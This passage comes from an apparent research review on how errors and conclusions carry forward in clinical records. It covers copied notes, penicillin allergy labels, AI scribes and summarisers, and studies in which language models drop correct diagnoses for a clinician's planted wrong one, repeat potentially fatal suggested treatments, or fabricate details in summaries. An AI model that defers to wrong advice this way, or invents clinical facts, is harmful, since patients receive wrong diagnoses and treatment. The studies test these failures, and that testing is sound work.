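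The 86% figure makes the notes sound worse than they are, because the notes are long. A typical note in the sample had about 6,300 characters of copied text and three errors, or roughly one error per 2,000 characters. Most copied statements were presumably correct, and a reader who ignored all copied text would discard far more correct information than errors. But 450 of the 521 errors were in the assessment and plan, the part that matters most to a later reader.

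Copying can also make one observation look like two. In 18 of the notes, the physical examination consisted entirely of another author's text, so an agent that read both the original note and the copy might count one examination twice.

It is harder to say how many of the errors came from copying. The reviewer did not check typed text, so the study cannot show that copied text is less accurate than typed text. Only out-of-date statements rose with the copied share of a note, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.22). If copying were the main cause, one would expect every kind of error to rise. Omissions are common for other reasons too. *Lost in transcription* (2025), a study of surgical ward rounds, found that nearly a third of the discussion directly relevant to patients' care never reached their notes.

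The study also covered one unit in one hospital, used a single reviewer, and did not measure harm to patients. Its count could be too low because the reviewer had no way to check what patients said about their symptoms. It could also be too high, because the reviewer may have marked a note as wrong based on an order placed shortly after the doctor signed the note.

### Why clinicians defend copying

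For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at the same university about copying. One called it "a survival mechanism". Another described carrying notes forward as the backbone of inpatient charting, because it keeps a changing team working from the same account of the patient. Some said copying can make a note more accurate, since pasting a radiology report keeps the radiologist's exact words, which retyping may not. Updating yesterday's note also leaves the important information where colleagues expect to find it.

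All 22 also said that copying can introduce errors, and several called it a necessary evil. They had volunteered for the interviews while the institution was discussing whether to restrict or ban copying, which may have made some of them keener to defend it. Their defence is still reasonable, because if every doctor wrote every note from scratch, the team would regularly lose what earlier doctors had found out, which is the same mistake as discarding a correct diagnosis.

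Hersh (2007), in *Copy and Paste*, suggests a compromise based on how quickly information changes. Doctors could freely copy verified history, such as a past operation, if they note its source, but should not copy recent information that is likely to change, such as a physical examination. This rule would have prevented "No new imaging", but it would not have helped the man with the history of "PE", because a past blood clot is the kind of fact it allows doctors to copy, and nobody had verified it.

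Even when readers notice an error, they may leave it in. A surgeon told Lee and colleagues about a note that said a wound had been closed with staples. The surgeon knew this was false, because they never use staples on skin, but had no time to correct it and did not tell the note's author. In another case, a resident had written in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, while text copied from the day before still said it was in. Lee and colleagues distinguish "passive acceptors", who leave small errors alone, from "active editors", who fix them, and say the same surgeon can be either, depending on how busy the shift is. So an agent should not assume a statement is correct just because several doctors have signed notes containing it.

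### Does copying harm patients?

The clearest evidence comes from individual cases. Hersh describes a 77-year-old woman who was admitted to hospital during chemotherapy. The admitting doctor wrote that she would receive heparin to prevent blood clots, but nobody ordered it. When another team took over the next day, its doctor copied the plan. The same text went into the notes for four consecutive days, and a resident and a senior physician signed each one. She left without receiving heparin and returned two days later with a clot in her lungs. The original mistake was the missing order, and she might have had a clot even with heparin. Copying hid the mistake because each day's note gave readers the impression that someone had already taken care of clot prevention.

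There is little evidence on how often this happens. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link heavy duplication to readmissions and hospital-acquired infections, and report that banning copy-paste has reduced readmissions, though the bans did not last. The links are hard to interpret because sicker patients tend to have longer, more repetitive records and also tend to be readmitted. Al Bahrani and Medhi (2023), in *Copy-Pasting in Patients’ Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)*, reviewed the literature and concluded that direct evidence of risk to patients remains limited.

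Better data exist on the related question of what doctors do when a diagnosis is already in the chart. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with a history of heart failure who were short of breath. Before the physician saw each patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure. The figures below adjust for age, other illnesses and known risk factors for clots, and compare visits to the same physician.

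| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Tested for BNP | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Clots turned out to be about as common whether or not the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure, so the mention was not evidence against a clot. Physicians still tested for clots less often when they saw it. During the visit, they found about one in fifteen of the clots that were eventually diagnosed when the entry mentioned heart failure, compared with about one in five when it did not.

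The study was observational, and Ly and colleagues give another possible explanation. Patients who blame their heart failure may tell both the nurse and the physician, so the physician may be responding to the patient and not to the chart. The nurse may also have known something that is not in the data. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays led to worse outcomes. They suggest initially giving physicians the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis, though this would also withhold correct diagnoses.

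### Penicillin allergy: a label that outlives its evidence

Suppose the woman in the emergency department does have pneumonia, but her chart also lists a penicillin allergy, a conclusion that somebody may have reached seventy years ago. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the treatment agent would have to choose another antibiotic, probably a less suitable one.

Penicillin allergy labels often start when a sick toddler develops a rash while taking penicillin. According to VUMC News' *World first clinical trial to help millions with penicillin allergies* (2023), at least 75% of these labels date from the first three years of life, and most of the rashes behind them were not allergic reactions. Many came from the virus that had made the child ill. The label can stay in the record for life, even though the rash goes away within days.

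The share of people with a penicillin allergy label varies by country. *Prolonged versus single dose in penicillin oral challenge testing* (2025) collects estimates of about 10% of hospital patients in Australia and Montreal, 5% in Denmark and 3.2% in South Africa. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice* (2025) reports that about 6% of the UK population has a label, and that fewer than one in ten people who think they are allergic really are. In a US primary care programme described in *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care* (2026), 84 of the 87 patients who completed testing were not allergic.

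Patients with a penicillin allergy label stay in hospital longer, acquire more drug-resistant infections and die more often. This may be partly because they are sicker to begin with, but a randomised trial called ALABAMA has shown that removing the label benefits primary care patients, according to *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* (2026).

The labels last partly because charts seldom show what they are based on. In most record systems the fields for the type and severity of a reaction are optional, and *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (2025) reports that 30–50% of drug allergy labels lack the details needed to judge the risk. Doctors also take a personal risk when they remove a label. The British family doctors in the study of general practice knew that wrong labels do harm, but rarely challenged them because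 they feared for their patients and their own professional standing. A patient whose label is wrongly removed may soon have a severe reaction that is easy to trace to the doctor's decision, while the harm from wrongly keeping a label is spread over years of second-choice antibiotics and is unlikely to be traced to anyone.

Doctors can check the label by giving the patient some penicillin under supervision. The usual method starts with skin tests, which need a specialist. *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2023) reports PALACE, a randomised trial of whether low-risk patients could skip the skin tests. The researchers selected adults using a short score based on how long ago the reaction happened, how severe it was and whether it needed treatment. About 190 patients took an oral dose straight away, and another 190 had skin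 tests first. One patient in each group, or about 0.5%, had an allergic reaction to the oral dose, and the direct method met the trial's standard for being no worse than the usual one. There were no serious adverse events. The results do not apply to people with higher scores, such as those whose reaction was both recent and severe. For them the label may well be right, and ignoring it could be fatal.

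Most patients accept the result of the test. Six months later, Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues telephoned 351 of the patients who had lost their label (*Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, 2024). Of these, 23 (6.6%) still considered themselves allergic and 34 (9.7%) were avoiding penicillin. Some had reason to believe they were allergic, since 18 of the 23 had had an adverse event after the test, and several of those events looked like new immune reactions.

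The correction does not always reach other records. Some patients in the American programme had already tested negative elsewhere, but their charts still listed the allergy. A German hospital surveyed the family doctors of patients whose labels it had removed, and 13 replied. *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* (2026) reports that only three said the discharge letter mentioned the removal. Ten of the 13 had "no penicillin allergy" on file, but nine of those ten had never known about the allergy label, so their records had not needed correcting.

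### AI tools that write and summarise charts

Hospitals now use two kinds of AI tool that could change how much copying goes on. Ambient scribes draft a note from the conversation between doctor and patient, which might reduce copying because the doctor starts with a fresh draft. Chart summarisers condense the existing notes, which can include copied errors.

Most studies have looked at the errors these tools add or the information they leave out. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found that 1.47% of the sentences contained something with no basis in the source, and that 44% of these fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence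 chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool built into their record system. They mostly liked the summaries, and complained more often about missing or confusing information than about fabrications. But one summary changed the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which can affect whether surgery is offered.

Scribes make similar mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a heart clinic where a patient mentioned a history of cancer and the scribe's draft advised the patient to "continue chemotherapy". If the cardiologist had signed it, it would have looked to the next reader like a specialist's instruction. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports that clinicians at one medical group checked random notes themselves and found that inventions and omissions were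 infrequent. However, doctors checking their own notes may miss the same errors twice.

There is much less evidence on whether these tools repeat or remove errors that are already in the chart. In December 2025, Corby and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how scribes affect the amount of copied text. They suggest this is partly because research on scribes has focused on outpatient clinics, whereas copying is heaviest in hospitals. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026), which describes itself as the first study of its kind in intensive care, tested whether a model could turn the discussion on a ward round into a usable note. It did not test whether doctors then copied less.

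The usual way of counting errors in AI-written summaries would miss mistakes copied from the record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) compared summaries of 100 emergency visits, written by the older models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with the physicians' original notes, and treated those notes as the truth. By that standard, a summary that repeats a history of "PE" from the note is accurate even if that history is wrong, and one that leaves it out has made an omission. A better test would put a known error into a chart that also contains the evidence against it, then check whether the summary repeats the error, drops it or points out the conflict.

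Summaries can also make an old conclusion harder to check. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, give the invented example of a woman who developed a lung clot after a long flight while taking oral contraceptives. Her summary reads "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation", which is correct but leaves out the flight and the contraceptives, so the next clinician cannot tell what may have caused the clot. Smith and Judeh warn that AI could spread errors faster and less visibly than copy-paste does, although they say the size of this risk is uncertain, and Smith works for a company that reviews hospital documentation. They recommend that each statement in a summary link to its source. Tsou et al. (2017), in *Safe practices for copy and paste in the EHR*, similarly recommended that copied text be easy to identify and come with a record of its origin.

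## Do models defer to a clinician's diagnosis?

Language models defer to clinicians' conclusions, but some defer much more than others. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models both good and bad advice on the same cases, so their study shows both the benefits and the harms of deference.

### Good and bad advice on the same cases

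The study used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases together with specialists' discussion of them. Each model read a case up to the point where the specialists start to reason. It then gave a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps. It did this in three conditions:

- Alone, with only the case to read.
- After expert input, which listed the diagnoses that the specialists had considered, including the correct one, and the tests that led them to it.
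- After misleading input, which was the same list without the correct diagnosis, followed by next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

Lopez and colleagues prompted the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, counting a model again for each different amount of reasoning, and ran every case 20 times in each condition. The table shows how often six of the configurations listed the correct diagnosis.

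| Configuration | Alone | After expert input | After misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Expert input raised the figure by an average of 20.4 percentage points across all 21 configurations, and the improvement was significant in every one. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The drop ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, and was significant in 14 configurations.

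This was a mild form of bad advice, because the clinician left out the correct diagnosis but never argued against it. A competent clinician's omission is some evidence against a diagnosis, so a small drop in accuracy might be reasonable, but GPT-4o lost more than half of its correct answers.

The average loss may understate the loss for new patients, because some models may remember older cases from their training data. Lopez and colleagues could check this for 17 configurations. By their figures, the loss from misleading input was about five points larger on cases published after a model's training data ended than on earlier ones. The paper's text reports no consistent advantage for older cases, but its table marks all four configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as significantly worse on newer cases after misleading input. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had the largest losses, and every case in the set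 was published after their training data ended.

### Copying or better reasoning?

The gain from expert input is hard to interpret because the expert's list contained the answer. A model that copied the whole list would score as well as one that used it to reassess the case.

Models certainly copied the expert to some extent. They shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs when working alone and in 93.5% after seeing the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. But all 21 configurations also put the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input. This is harder to explain by copying alone, because the model still had to pick the right item from the list.

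Picking an answer from a list is much easier than producing one, though. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases and found them right 76.9% of the time with answer options and 57.0% without. That gap is about as large as the average gain from expert input, although the tasks and scoring differ.

A clinician who already has the correct diagnosis on their list learns little when the model repeats it. The model could help most when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, but in those cases showing it the clinician's list makes it less likely to find the answer.

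### How often does the clinician need to be right?

Lopez and colleagues do not calculate a break-even point, but their averages imply one. Let p be the share of clinician input that is of the expert kind. Input then raises the model's accuracy on average if

20.4p > 5.4(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 5.4/25.8, or about 21%. The same sum gives 46% for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning has nothing to lose on these cases.

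Most clinicians presumably do better than that, so the calculation seems to favour showing models the clinician's view, but the study's results with real clinicians point the other way. Of 92 submissions from 28 clinicians on six other cases, 67 (73%) were not of the misleading kind. GPT-4o, the only model tested on these cases, listed the correct diagnosis in 98.5% of runs without the submissions and in 89.3% after reading them (pooled from the paper's case-by-case counts).

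It did worse because it was already right 98.5% of the time on its own, so it could improve by at most 1.5 points. The break-even point depends on that starting accuracy. Almost all of the loss came from one case, in which nine of the 14 clinicians had missed the diagnosis. When GPT-4o read those nine submissions, its correct runs fell from 162 of 180 to 4.

An average can hide a case like this. A loss of 5.4 points could mean that every patient is slightly less likely to get the correct diagnosis, or that a few patients who would have been diagnosed correctly are now misdiagnosed almost every time. In the latter situation, another run or another agent reading the same note would probably make the same mistake.

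The 21% figure also gives every diagnosis equal weight. If losing one diagnosis did as much harm as gaining ten did good, the break-even point would rise to 73%. A hospital that expects clinicians to be wrong mainly about rare and dangerous diseases should therefore not rely on the simple average.

### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading input also included recommendations for harmful actions, such as starting high-dose steroids and prescribing iron tablets at discharge for a patient with pernicious anaemia, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B12. Clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate how much harm 246 such actions could do. The table gives averages over the 21 configurations.

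| Possible harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models repeated the most dangerous suggestions less often, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones. The reported percentages are consistent with only 27 steps in this group, so one step would change a model's score by almost four points.

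Some of this repetition would have happened anyway. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its average overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most about half a point after it saw them, so it was apparently suggesting many of them on its own.

The last column of the table shows what happens if a hospital runs the model 20 times and keeps only the steps that recur in most runs. This filter removes 83.5% of the repeated steps in the "death" group, and in 10 of the 21 configurations it removes all of them. But the comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a step that appears in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20. A single run would therefore contain far fewer harmful steps than the first column shows.

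The filter also discards good advice. Models repeated 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps often enough for them to survive, repeated 20.5% too rarely, and never repeated the rest. The filter works least well where it is most needed, since GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs. GPT-4o also kept 95.8% of the helpful steps, the highest share of any configuration, which suggests it was accepting whatever the clinician wrote.

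### Keeping a correct answer and moving to a better one

A fair test has to measure whether a model can resist bad advice and accept good advice, since a model that never changes its answer can only do the first. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models for both abilities using a method called "stick-or-switch", which introduces the options of multiple-choice medical questions one at a time.

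1. The model chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer.
2. If it chooses correctly, the user proposes another wrong answer and asks whether it would like to stick or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out.
3. In a separate version, the first choice is between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If the model correctly picks "none of the above", the user proposes either the correct answer or another wrong one.

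The results below are for questions based on real cases from the journals of the American Medical Association.

| Model | Correct with all options shown at once | Kept the correct answer to the end | Moved to the correct answer | Moved to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 94.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 59.7% |
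| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 52.5% | 38.9% | 70.6% | 47.7% |

The last two columns work like a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 accept correct suggestions about equally often, but a switch by GPT-5.2 is much better evidence that the suggestion was right. Its likelihood ratio is 4.6, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4o. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-5.2's ratio was about 22. A switch by Qwen 3 32B is not evidence that the suggestion was right.

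Guo and colleagues conclude that most models tend towards "blind switching", accepting correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. Their averages don't really support this, because the two rates differ by 23 points. The description does fit three of the Qwen 3 models, but their scores for keeping a correct answer look odd. They are close to one in eight on two sets of questions and one in sixteen on the third, as if the models had tossed a coin at each turn. That may reflect a problem with the test format rather than trust in the user. Without these three models, the average loss on the journal cases falls from about 14 points to about 7.

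Models were less likely to keep a correct answer when it was "none of the above." GPT-5.2 kept a correct answer in 76.2% of the journal cases, but kept a correct "none of the above" in only 49.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 52.5% and 19.2%. A treatment agent that correctly rules out both pneumonia and heart failure may therefore be easily persuaded to accept one of them.

The users in these tests gave no reasons, but in a similar test by Lopez and colleagues, the model named a final diagnosis and a clinician then argued for a different one with five supporting points. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time and to the wrong one 97.0% of the time. At the other extreme, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B switched to the correct diagnosis 11.9% of the time and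 to the wrong one 6.6% of the time.

Leaving out the clinician's reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when they gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 73.9% when they gave none. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though their experiment cannot confirm this.

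### Planting a false diagnosis

Fang and colleagues let each model make a diagnosis, then told it that experienced clinicians favoured a specific wrong one, without adding any clinical findings. They then looked for that wrong diagnosis in the model's answer. GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2% of all cases, and Med42-8B, a small medical model, did so in 37.3%. The models could decline to answer, but they changed to a wrong diagnosis more often than they declined.

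A model asked to reconsider may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the clinician's advice, so the replacement diagnosis helps show whether it followed that advice. When six of the seven models abandoned a correct diagnosis, they switched to the clinician's planted, incorrect one in 73% to 97% of cases. The seventh, GPT-OSS-20B, did so in about half. Most of the lost diagnoses were therefore replaced by the clinician's. The four medical models lost more correct diagnoses than the three general ones, so medical training does not guarantee resistance to a clinician's mistake.

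A model that has already answered a question can still defer to a clinician who disagrees. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,273 medical licensing questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.2% with no hint and an average of 89.3% when the question included a hint towards a wrong answer. Its score fell to 54.0% when the user responded to its answer by saying that a senior clinician favoured a wrong option. GPT-4.1's score barely changed in the same test, from 92.5% to 92.0%.

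Part of Claude's drop may have come from the second request itself. When Manczak and colleagues suggested no answer and asked it to remove any unsupported assumptions, its score still fell to 69.6%. A plausible argument lowered scores more than a suggested answer alone. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write short, medically accurate passages that favoured a wrong option, and presented them as information the user had found. With these passages, Claude's score fell to 13.5% and GPT-4.1's to 47.8%.

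*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) also found that models gave in more often after they had answered. In 1.2 million trials with five open models, the models accepted a false claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the question and 7.0% when it came after a correct answer. Invented sources made the claim more persuasive when it came with the question but less persuasive when it came after the answer. The models spent more of their written reasoning examining the sources once they had answered, which may explain this difference.

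These rates are far lower than in the other studies, perhaps because the studies used different questions. Ping and colleagues found that susceptibility varied more between questions than between models. A figure such as "7%" or "37%" therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model, and is not a general rate of deference.

A false diagnosis can also change how a model describes the evidence. Dang, Mazza and Pendgaonkar (2026), in *SICD*, wrote ten emergency cases and asked models to explain why each was really an unrelated disease. In the first case, a lung clot, GPT-4o-mini reorganised the findings around Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a thyroid disease. Claude Haiku objected that the patient had a clot, and rejected the false diagnosis in 80% of cases. The test is small, and its strongest prompt is closer to an instruction than to a colleague's opinion.

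A planted diagnosis can sway a model even if the disease does not exist. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Gemma 3 moved a correct diagnosis off the top of its list within one turn because a patient believed they had the invented "Vorliera syndrome".

Planted evidence has a similar effect. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports that misleading findings lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points in 318 cases. The paper also compares repeating a finding already in the case with adding irrelevant text. The model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither addition provided new evidence. Some of these differences may be chance, but models may also give repeated evidence extra weight.

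*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a test in which models summarised medical notes with unconfirmed diagnoses inserted. The summaries carried some of these diagnoses forward, but nearly always as "possible", and stated them as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. The models mostly avoided the change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" that happens in human notes. However, the unconfirmed diagnoses stayed in the record, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them.

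### What reduces the harm?

The simplest remedy that Lopez and colleagues tried was to precede the clinician's list with a message in which the clinician admits to low confidence and possible errors. With this message, all three models tested (GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost to misleading input, and they kept the gains from expert input. After misleading input, for example, Claude listed the correct diagnosis in 67.3% of runs without the message and 73.0% with it, slightly above the 70.5% it achieved without any clinician input.

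The paper's example of misleading input with this statement includes the correct diagnosis. This is probably an error in the table, because Claude scored about 90% when the correct diagnosis was on the list.

The message combines doubt with an instruction not to let the clinician's reasoning affect the model's conclusions, and either part could have produced the effect. But a different prompt that only described the clinician as inexperienced and prone to mistakes worked about as well on this measure, which suggests that information about the source's reliability has an effect on its own.

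In the experiment, the same statement came before both good and bad advice, so the model could not use it to tell them apart. The benefit must therefore have come from a general change in how the model used the list. The models seem to have kept adding diagnoses from it while becoming less willing to drop their own. A real clinician's doubt could be more informative if clinicians are less sure when they are wrong, but it would not help with confident mistakes.

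Prompts that expressed doubt worked less well against the most dangerous advice. On average, the three models repeated 53.1% of mildly harmful steps without these prompts and 20.7% with them, but for potentially fatal steps the rate only fell from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps without the prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them. The prompts also did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini put the correct diagnosis first.

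Lopez and colleagues recommend asking models that tend to conform for their own diagnosis before showing them the clinician's. Manczak's and Ping's results suggest that this helps only if someone keeps and reads the first answer, since the model may abandon it once it sees the clinician's. In an automated pipeline, the developer would have to save the first answer separately.

Training is another option. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and found that a model could be good at diagnosis and still give up correct answers under pressure. Their fine-tuning method nearly eliminated this problem. But a model that never changed its answers would do equally well on that measure, so the method is useful only if the model still accepts valid corrections.

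More reasoning made some models less susceptible to misleading input. Such input lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points with no reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points with low to high reasoning. The drop for Qwen3-80B was 11.7 points in its ordinary version and 3.9 in its reasoning version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop stayed between 1.6 and 4.9 points with no consistent pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro's score barely fell at either setting. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the repetition of harmful steps across model families.

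Reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to correct. Without reasoning, it accepted 86.4% of a clinician's correct arguments and 45.7% of the wrong ones. With high reasoning, it accepted 26.3% of the correct arguments and 6.2% of the wrong ones. The arguments it accepted were more likely to be correct, but it rejected most valid corrections. On these figures, the version without reasoning gains more from an argument if the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements, and the reasoning version does better below that. This comparison counts only the effect of the argument, not the reasoning version's advantage of starting with more correct diagnoses.

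## Do a model's own earlier errors cause new ones?

An agent's inherited conclusions include its own earlier mistakes. If the treatment agent wrongly settled on pneumonia in its first turn, it may pick the right antibiotic for pneumonia in its second, and the patient still gets the wrong drug. It is less clear whether seeing its own mistakes also makes a model more likely to make new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this effect self-conditioning and tested for it with a task simple enough to tell old errors from new ones.

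### The running-sum experiment

The model starts with a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total, and replies with only the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

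To see what errors do, Sinha and colleagues rewrite the model's side of the conversation. They replace its earlier replies with totals of their own, in the same format, and choose how many of them to make wrong. Here is a five-turn example that uses words and numbers from their prompt, with invented errors:

| Turn | Word | Number | True total | Total shown in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
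| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 12 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −20 |
| 5 | could | 25 | −14 | the model answers |

The planted mistake is at turn 3. Turn 4 subtracts 32 correctly, but from the wrong total. At turn 5, the test scores only whether the model updates the preceding total correctly, so 5 is a right answer (−20 plus 25) even though the true total is −14. An answer of 8 would be a new error. Sinha and colleagues call this measure turn accuracy and compare it at turn 100 across histories with different shares of errors.

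Scoring the update alone matters because many failures on long tasks come from wrong values carried over from earlier steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, calls a turn a "cascade error" if it is correct in itself but starts from a wrong earlier result. Cascade errors were the largest class of errors specific to long tasks, and a model could make them without any self-conditioning.

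### Errors and length have separate effects

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. It was also below its starting level when the history contained no errors, so a long context does some harm by itself. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoided this harm and were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. But planted errors lowered their accuracy too, and this effect seemed, if anything, to grow with model size.

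The scoring can't explain much of the drop. A model that noticed the mistake at turn 3 and gave the true total, −14, would lose a point, but the models had no realistic way to recompute a total from 100 words. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model continues its context in the most likely way, so if the context shows an assistant that often gets sums wrong, another wrong sum is likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns. In 2023, Muru Zhang and others described an earlier version of this idea, the "snowballing" of hallucinations, in which a model that has made a false claim makes more false claims to support it.

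### How this differs from ordinary compounding

Long tasks would be hard even if past errors had no influence. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, this probability drops below 50% at step 69. The number of steps a model can do with an overall success rate of s is ln(s)/ln(p), so a small improvement in p can add many steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 693.

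The formula assumes that p stays constant, but with self-conditioning, p falls once the context contains errors. Suppose a model is 99% accurate with a clean history and 95% accurate after its first mistake (both figures are invented). Over 100 steps, it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 if its accuracy had stayed at 99%.

But the model's chance of a flawless run is 37% in both cases, because self-conditioning starts only after a first error. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in the running-sum test, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Something else must cause these first errors, such as the difficulty of looking up a number and keeping a total at once. Sinha and colleagues found that models did each part much better alone.

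Self-conditioning matters most in tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects errors, it has about a 10% chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, that rises to about 60%. An agent that becomes less reliable after an error is presumably also worse at correcting it.

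### Why did reasoning models resist?

Qwen3 models in reasoning mode showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see.
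- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may think about each turn afresh.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of removing earlier reasoning, because the Qwen3 models had both. One could test the same trained model twice on a history with planted errors, once with its earlier reasoning removed and once with it kept. If the planted errors cause new ones only when the reasoning is kept, then removing it protects the model. If they cause new ones in neither case, the training is the better explanation. The kept reasoning would have to match the planted totals, or the model would also have to handle a contradiction between them.

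The reverse test would remove earlier reasoning from a model without this training. Sinha and colleagues tried this with ordinary models that they had asked to think step by step, but the models stopped reasoning altogether, apparently because the history contained answers with no reasoning. When the researchers instead wrote matching step-by-step reasoning into the history of Gemma3 models, earlier errors still made later answers worse. Written reasoning alone therefore can't be the explanation, but both of the researchers' explanations remain possible.

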